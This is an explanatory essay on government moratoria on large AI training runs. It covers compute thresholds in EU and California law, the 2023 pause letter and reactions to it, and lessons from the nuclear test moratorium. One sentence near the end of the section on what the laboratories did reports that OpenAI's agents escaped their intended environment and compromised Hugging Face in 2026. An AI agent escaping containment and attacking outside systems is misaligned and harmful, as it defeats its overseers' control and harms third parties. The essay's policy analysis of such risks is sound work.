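# Can Government Moratoria on Large AI Training Runs Contain AI Risk?

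## What a halt on AI training is, and what would make one credible

A moratorium on AI training is a suspension of the large computations that produce new AI models, imposed by a public authority or agreed between governments. It lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model) for six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily.

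People disagree about whether a halt of this kind could credibly reduce the risks of advanced AI. One sceptical view is that government decrees can stop an activity in an emergency but cannot govern it for long. Much of the evidence for and against that view comes from moratoria on nuclear tests, fishing, whaling and biological research, rather than from AI.

Supporters of a halt worry about misuse, such as someone using a model to launch cyberattacks or build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Supporters also fear loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Competition makes both risks worse because it pushes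 developers to put speed ahead of risk management, and safeguards fall behind the models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds war between great powers and a lasting authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and favour a halt.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. To build one, a developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through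 reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The training run is the computation that turns data into a model, and most legal definitions of it include both pre-training and post-training.

Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so they use more computation per question.

Compute is the amount of calculation a training run takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep one chip busy for about 8,000 years, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days.

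### Why large runs are a natural thing to regulate

Tens of thousands of chips in one place are hard to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. It puts the biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, with a power draw of 1,246 megawatts. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. A handful of factories make virtually all the high-end chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and lithography machines.

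This picture has gaps. In September 2026, the explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with only an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Developers may also learn to spread a run over many small sites. Because of this possibility, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register clusters above a certain speed or memory size, as well as regulate the models themselves.

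Still, training is a far better place to intervene than any later stage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Its weights are a file of perhaps a terabyte, which anyone with access can copy, and a government that deleted the file could hardly prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Regulators who intervened only after training would therefore have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

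### Why "GPT-5-class" would not work as a legal limit

If a government had banned the training of "GPT-5-class" models in 2023, OpenAI could have complied by choosing another name, since it decides which model is called GPT-5. Something similar happened without a ban. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at "GPT-5" that was released under a lower number.

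The phrase also fails as a measure of size. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. On that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a product release made up of several models and a router that picks one for each question.

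A compute threshold avoids most of this. It is a number that applies to every developer, and a developer can tell before starting whether a run will cross it, from the planned number of chips and weeks of training. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments have not relied on one because developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even after release.

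But the GPT-5 episode also counts against compute thresholds. A cap set just under GPT-4.5's compute would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI finding more productive ways to do post-training. In its rough illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million. As methods improve, the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model, so someone needs the power to adjust any fixed limit.

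### What thresholds in current law do

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. The European Union and California both have such rules in force. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the EU's duties, and *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the California statute.

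| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
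| California SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published safety framework with a yearly review, and regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risk from internal use |

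Europe's 10²⁵ threshold is more flexible than it looks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that crosses it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider may contest this classification. The Commission may also put a model in the same class by its own decision. Under Article 52, in the copy kept by the law firm Hannes Snellman, providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the high-impact test or they know that it will. The Commission can amend the threshold and is reviewing it.

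SB 53 counts the compute used in the original run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so developers can't stay under the compute threshold by moving some of the training to a later stage. It also covers a developer from the moment it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

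None of these laws forbids a training run, however large, as long as the developer meets the requirements for paperwork, tests and precautions. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that they also don't address inference.

A moratorium could use the same unit but ban training runs above a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes "regulated" thresholds, above which an activity needs a licence or monitoring, from "strict" ones, above which it is illegal. It compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, four of which specify a strict limit on training compute. These limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest would outlaw runs a tenth the size of those the EU presumes to carry systemic risk. The highest would not have stopped any run publicly known by mid-2026, since it is about twice the size of the largest, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI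 estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The longer governments wait to adopt a given compute threshold, the more models will have crossed it. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was probably Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth means more cases to handle under a reporting law, and it would increase the number of companies that stand to lose from a prohibition at that level.

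### Pauses, moratoria, bans and pacing

A pause is any temporary stop. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, and its competitors need not join in. A government moratorium is backed by law or treaty and ends on a set date or when some condition is met. A permanent ban has no built-in end.

In practice, a moratorium and a ban can be hard to tell apart. Barnett and Scher define the "Halt" they want as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. A company deciding whether to keep its training staff would probably treat a moratorium that long as a ban.

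Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping training. California legislators introduced bills for both pacing and a halt in early December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. SB 27 would instead pace the largest developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cap the share of compute such a developer may spend on frontier research and make the developer wait before using a new model to automate that research. Pacing may burden companies less than a halt would, but Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same machinery for either, because in both cases it has to know how the chips are being used.

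### Five questions to put to any halt

A halt is credible when the parties to it and their rivals have good reason to expect it to hold, which takes more than good intentions and strict wording. Whether they have that reason depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to a fishing moratorium as well as to an AI treaty.

1. Whom does it bind? A rule may cover one company, one country's companies, or every state able to do the thing. Barnett's view is that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so that lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international assurance.

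2. What does it measure? Work tends to move to whatever the rule leaves out. A cap on single training runs, for example, would not touch the experiments between them, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

3. Can others see a breach? Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use "verification" for the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to the rules. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, they write, but most of the technical methods need years of development. Existing law offers little to build on: according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have no independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

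4. What follows a breach? SB 53 relies on civil penalties. Those may be enough to get a report filed on time. They would weigh much less with a company that expected a forbidden model to earn billions, and nothing at all with a foreign government.

5. What ends the halt? A fixed date is easy to administer, but chips go on piling up in the meantime, and developers can put them all to work the day after (the usual name for this stock is a compute overhang). A condition, such as proof that a model is safe, ties the end to the reason for stopping. Somebody then has to decide when the condition is met, and the companies and governments waiting to resume will want a say in who that is.

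## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

The best-known call to halt AI training is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

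### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

The institute argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also cited OpenAI's own recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased compute. The institute argued that this point had come.

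The pause would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that laboratories could continue all their other AI research and keep selling their existing systems. Only a very small number of developers were able to train systems above GPT-4, so only they would have had to stop.

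Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing capacity, require watermarks on synthetic content, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The institute admitted in its FAQ that this work would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would get the companies talking to each other and give politicians a reason to act. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, later took the view that there would have been no good way to use the time from a pause in 2023.

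More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. They included Bengio and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI built its own models. The count eventually reached 31,810. Some early names were false because people shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and others added fake signatures as a prank or out of malice. The institute says it tightened its checks and that the prominent names at the top of the list are genuine. Hardly any of the signatories had a training run to stop, so even a fully verified list would measure only concern.

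### How the five questions apply

All five questions from the previous section were still open when the letter came out.

The letter was not binding. The Future of Life Institute thought the laboratories might privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This reasonably explains why a joint pause might hold once it had begun, but not how it would begin, since each laboratory would still be waiting for the others to commit.

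The letter also gave no unit for measuring whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested in its FAQ that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not specify one. Setting a threshold would have been difficult because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and a rival that wanted to stay below the limit would have had to guess where it was. The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a set of recommendations published on 12 April, relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next-largest model.

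Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced the same problem in May 2023, when a senator asked him how a law should define the models it covers. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest to define, but that it might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but admitted that this was harder to define.

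The institute also did not explain in the letter how anyone would verify the pause, as Kahn pointed out on the day. Under its recommendations of 12 April, governments would monitor how data centres used their compute, cloud providers and chip suppliers would check who their customers were, and firmware on the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised runs. But governments had none of this in place and the institute wanted the pause to start at once, so a pause in spring 2023 would have depended on the companies' word.

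A laboratory that broke the pause would have risked only embarrassment and a government moratorium. The institute left the terms of that moratorium to governments.

The most confused part of the proposal was when the pause would end. The letter asked for "at least 6 months", which set a minimum and left room for extension. In its April recommendations, however, the institute described the same pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer following the letter could have resumed in late September 2023 with nothing agreed, but if it had to wait for those protocols, it might still be waiting. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according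 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Yudkowsky's objection: six months is far too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed.

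He argued that a laboratory could build AI smarter than people without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce it. He also argued that current methods give developers no way to make such a system care about human beings, so the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he believed nobody would survive the first one here. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, so a six-month pause would change almost nothing.

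Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used for training) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute allowed for any training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

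That last proposal drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky added two days later that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose data centre the allies had bombed, not a nuclear first strike. He accepted that attacking a state for ignoring a treaty it never signed would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

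Yudkowsky's design for a halt is much more complete than the institute's. It covers every state, specifies a measure, and has a falling cap that allows for the problem GPT-5 later posed for fixed thresholds. Yudkowsky also addressed what enforcement against an unwilling country would involve. He omitted only a test for when training could resume.

The case for Yudkowsky's plan depends almost entirely on his premise that a powerful enough model would kill everyone. If that is true, the risk of nuclear retaliation may be the smaller danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at, say, 2%, and thinks safety research could reduce it further, would find it very hard to justify bombing another country's data centre. Yudkowsky acknowledged that critics could argue the treaty did not justify the force needed to uphold it.

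### Villasenor's objection: a government moratorium would not work

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, argued nearly the opposite in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings on 11 April 2023. He opposed the letter's fallback, a moratorium imposed by government, and specifically by the US government, but did not object to companies choosing to slow down.

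He first argued that a halt would delay the benefits of new uses of AI in drug development, diagnosis, education and legal services, and of other uses that nobody could foresee. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replied a year later that there was no reason to believe these benefits required vastly more complex and opaque systems, and that developers could build narrower ones instead. That argument has become harder to maintain. According to Axios, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, brought major gains across science, coding and professional work.

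Villasenor argued that no federal or state body had clear authority to order a halt. A campaign group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had just asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the commission's job is to protect consumers and competition, and a moratorium would stop companies from competing to build better models. Congress has broad but limited power to regulate commerce. Villasenor also thought there was a good but untested argument that the First Amendment gives a company the right to train a model on data it has gathered lawfully. Someone would therefore challenge any moratorium in court immediately, and a court order suspending a six-month halt for four or five months would use up most of it.

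The institute had no direct answer to this. It recommended a new national agency with enforcement powers, which Congress would first have to create.

The institute had a better case on enforcement. Villasenor expected the government to fall back on self-reporting, with companies and universities certifying that they were not doing forbidden work, and he saw no easy way to list who should certify. Without a whistleblower, he thought, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". Data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses.

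Frontier training in 2023 was harder to hide than computing in general. The institute noted in its April recommendations that a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that very few companies supplied those chips. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the facilities drew megawatts of power and were visible from space. Epoch AI's satellite surveys have since confirmed his account for many of the largest sites. But inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are doing, and the letter's exemptions made this harder to tell, because developers could keep running finished models and doing smaller research on the same chips they had agreed not to use for large training runs.

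Villasenor also asked who would set the size limit, in what units, and whether the moratorium would cover research that made powerful AI possible with less training. GPT-5 later showed that the last question was important.

He also expected disagreement as the six months ran out. Some people would want to extend the moratorium, others to lift it, and others to write new rules, and companies could not plan their hiring or research until this was settled. Other countries, which an American moratorium would not bind, would carry on investing. In its FAQ, the institute answered this concern by saying that nobody "wins" by building a system its makers can't control, and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

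The second reply holds only for a short pause. The institute had conceded that its list of work would take longer than six months, and a pause long enough to finish that work might well have been long enough for a rival to catch up. Tegmark later argued that fear of China was overblown, because China had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the United States had and the Communist Party was terrified of a company building something that could overthrow it. Those reasons suggest that China would control its own laboratories, but not that it would accept foreign checks on them.

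Other critics thought the institute had picked the wrong target. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the real harms came from concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression and damage to the information ecosystem, and had never come from AI being "too powerful". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, feared that the letter would add to the hype and help the companies. The institute answered that it also cared about present harms and that people could work on these alongside the risks raised in the letter. That is partly fair, but the pause would not have addressed models already on sale.

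### What the laboratories did

No laboratory paused. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when he wrote.

At an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, to which he replied, "We are not and won't for some time." According to Business Insider, he agreed with part of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had ignored. On 16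 May he told the Senate under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months.

If OpenAI kept to that, it went the whole period the letter covered without training GPT-5, for its own reasons. This fell short of the pause the institute had asked for, because nobody outside the company could check it, it did not include the other key actors, and OpenAI could decide for itself which model to call GPT-5. But it does show a weakness in short pauses. A developer that has just finished one large run and isn't ready for the next loses little or nothing by giving up six months of training.

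Google announced in May 2023 that its next model, Gemini, was already in training. By the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had incorporated his own AI laboratory, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced the company in July, and its training runs for Grok-3 and Grok 4 were among the largest of their time. He may have signed sincerely, since a person can want everyone to stop without being willing to stop alone, but other laboratories could not tell from his signature whether he would hold back.

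Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, when worried people were keeping quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He said companies had kept going because there was so much money to be made, and compared them to drivers racing towards a cliff in fog. Many of them, he said, believed that whoever won the race would gain enough power from the technology to stop the others.

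This differs from the explanation in the institute's FAQ, and the difference matters for policy. If laboratories race only because they fear their rivals won't stop, a trustworthy joint commitment might be enough. If each expects to win and then control the others, the leader has little reason to join, so somebody has to compel it. Tegmark was describing other people's motives, so his account is weak evidence for the second view, but the institute still moved towards it. In March 2024, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up, and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". In 2025 the institute published a call for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence.

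OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than 28 months after the letter. It had trained and released GPT-4.5 in the meantime, so the gap was not a sign of restraint. OpenAI did later pause part of its frontier development, but because of its own accident in the summer of 2026, when, as Axios reports, its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

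### Effects on public debate and regulation

The institute has claimed more success outside the laboratories. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It lists several developments since the letter, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. Aguirre's review a year after the letter added President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety.

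There is decent evidence that the letter affected the debate. Newspapers covered it heavily, and critics with views as different as Yudkowsky's and Villasenor's published replies within two weeks. When Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had signed the letter, went to testify to the Senate in May, Fortune (2023) introduced him as one of the experts who had called for the pause. The institute also reports that UNESCO used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics, though this is a much weaker request than stopping training runs.

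Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll taken after the letter can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind, and people who had spent the winter using ChatGPT had other reasons to worry about AI.

The evidence that the letter affected regulation is weak. Most of it comes from the institute and consists mainly of events that followed the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. Good Morning America attributed the growing attention to AI risk in May 2023 to breakthroughs like ChatGPT. The letter was a reaction to GPT-4, so the same product releases could have produced both the letter and the hearings. Separating the letter's effect from that of the releases would require something like drafts or testimony from officials who changed a rule because of the letter, and the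 institute's reviews contain nothing of that kind.

The idea of a pause reached the Senate hearing of 16 May, where Altman told senators that he favoured licences for powerful models and an agency able to revoke them. Senator Cory Booker then told Marcus that there was "no way to stop this moving forward" and asked what kind of agency Congress should create. Four months later, Marcus complained in the institute's anniversary statement that "[n]o new laws have passed" despite plenty of talk and photo opportunities.

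The EU and California later passed rules for frontier developers that resemble those the institute had wanted governments to develop during the pause, but the rules let training continue.

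## Nuclear weapons: test moratoria and the treaties that followed

Nuclear weapons are the first comparison that people on both sides of the AI debate make. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, the historian Ferguson (2023) calls the analogy obvious. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. Ferguson gives Yudkowsky's worldwide freeze on AI about the same chance of success as the Baruch Plan.

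Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to stop before building its first. Every later halt has the same flaw, since a freeze usually favors whoever is ahead when it starts.

The closer precedent for a halt on AI training is the long effort to stop nuclear tests, in which governments tried a moratorium first and then a treaty.

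### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified documents. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. By the late 1950s there was strong public pressure in many countries to stop the tests.

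The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt, in March 1958, just after finishing a large test series. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both blocs meet in Geneva to determine whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and proposed that treaty talks open on 31 October. All three countries held more tests in September and October, before the talks began.

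Eisenhower's science advisers had told him a halt to testing would favour the United States. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to be ahead in "nearly all weight classes" of weapon by the end of 1958. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, thought the country needed more tests to stay ahead.

The moratorium was a set of parallel announcements with no agreed text, and nobody had built the 170 stations. Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959 and then formally ended it, promising only to give notice before the United States tested again. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had said he would not test as long as the West did not. So through 1960 and most of 1961 the three powers were not testing, but none of them had a firm commitment from the others.

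France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government denounced the test as a cover for Western testing. Whether or not Soviet leaders believed this, Khrushchev had promised not to resume testing unless "the West" did, so the French test gave him an excuse to break his promise.

Both governments were under pressure to resume testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department told President Kennedy that the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered the country. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that his advisers also feared that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground. Without inspections, nobody could disprove this. In a Gallup poll of July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one.

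On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so within two days. It then carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* says their combined power exceeded that of all previous tests and puts the largest at 57 megatons. (The JFK Library counts 31 tests over three months and puts the largest at 58 megatons.) The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but with small underground explosions that were mainly a political gesture. It was not ready for a large atmospheric series until April 1962, when it began a series of about 40 tests. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt.

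The Soviet Union could not have improvised 30 atmospheric tests in two months, so its laboratories had almost certainly prepared the series during the moratorium. This is the nuclear equivalent of a compute overhang. The moratorium prevented nearly three years of fallout from the three powers' tests, but they probably carried out many of the postponed tests as soon as it ended, and the Soviet Union, having prepared for the end, got a head start of more than half a year in atmospheric testing.

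### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

The Geneva talks continued throughout the moratorium but stalled over underground tests, which were harder to identify than tests in the open air. An explosion in the open air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse, and radioactive debris that aircraft can sample from far away. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes the radio pulse as detectable at great range, though hard to tell from lightning beyond about 1,000 kilometres. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, and the tremor from a small explosion looks much like an earthquake. Settling a doubtful case required an on-site inspection.

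In January 1959 the Americans made the problem look worse by announcing that, according to new data from their own tests, seismographs would be unable to tell many more earthquakes from explosions than previously thought. They added that a country could muffle a test by a factor of 100 or more by setting it off in a huge cavity. The Soviet delegates took this as an attempt to wreck the talks. They were right to be suspicious about the earthquakes, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small ones the Soviet Union had. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

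In early 1960 the United States proposed to ban only tests that the planned network could verify, including underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on the Richter scale. The American negotiators defined the limit by what a seismograph would show because a limit in kilotons would have left the parties arguing about how well the rock had carried the shock. The two sides were fairly close to agreement on this plan, with a temporary moratorium on smaller tests, until Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

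The argument then narrowed to how many times a year inspectors could visit. The following figures for visits to Soviet territory come from Burr and Montford and from the National Academies.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | Some fixed number, to be settled by political leaders |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unexplained tremors | 3 |
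| Late 1961 | About 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | None |

Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise. Kennedy was privately willing to consider it, but neither he nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. They might not have had a treaty even if they had agreed on five. The American negotiator William Foster told his Soviet counterparts that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block an inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work or how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept. The Soviet Union offered three, and the Americans wanted eight to ten.

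Khrushchev said in public that inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs he gave another reason: they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An inspector who comes to check one thing also sees other things, so a government may refuse inspection even when it doesn't plan to cheat.

The Americans disagreed about how good the checks on compliance had to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system if it deterred cheating by making it risky. Conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could evade. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought having no treaty was riskier than having a flawed one.

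In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. This removed the need for inspectors, because each side could watch for the forbidden tests with its own instruments. They finished in ten days. The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspection system and no expiry date, though any party may withdraw. The earlier talks had failed, but according to the State Department's account, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, years of discussion had already resolved much of the disagreement.

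None of the three powers went back to testing in the atmosphere. The rule was easy to keep, partly because each could see whether the others were complying and partly because it hindered their weapons programmes fairly little. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only after Kennedy agreed to their conditions, including guarantees about continued testing. Both superpowers sometimes broke the treaty by letting radioactive material from underground tests drift across a border. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), they had a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both public criticism over such breaches.

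France and China never signed the treaty. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China carried out 23 in all, the last in 1980. Even so, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that measured fallout began to drop towards natural levels after the treaty took effect. The treaty worked as a public health measure but did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground testing became routine.

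### The comprehensive ban, still not in force

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty remained unratified in the Senate into the 1980s, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The main nuclear powers did not stop underground testing until the end of the Cold War. The United States last tested in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, opened for signature in 1996.

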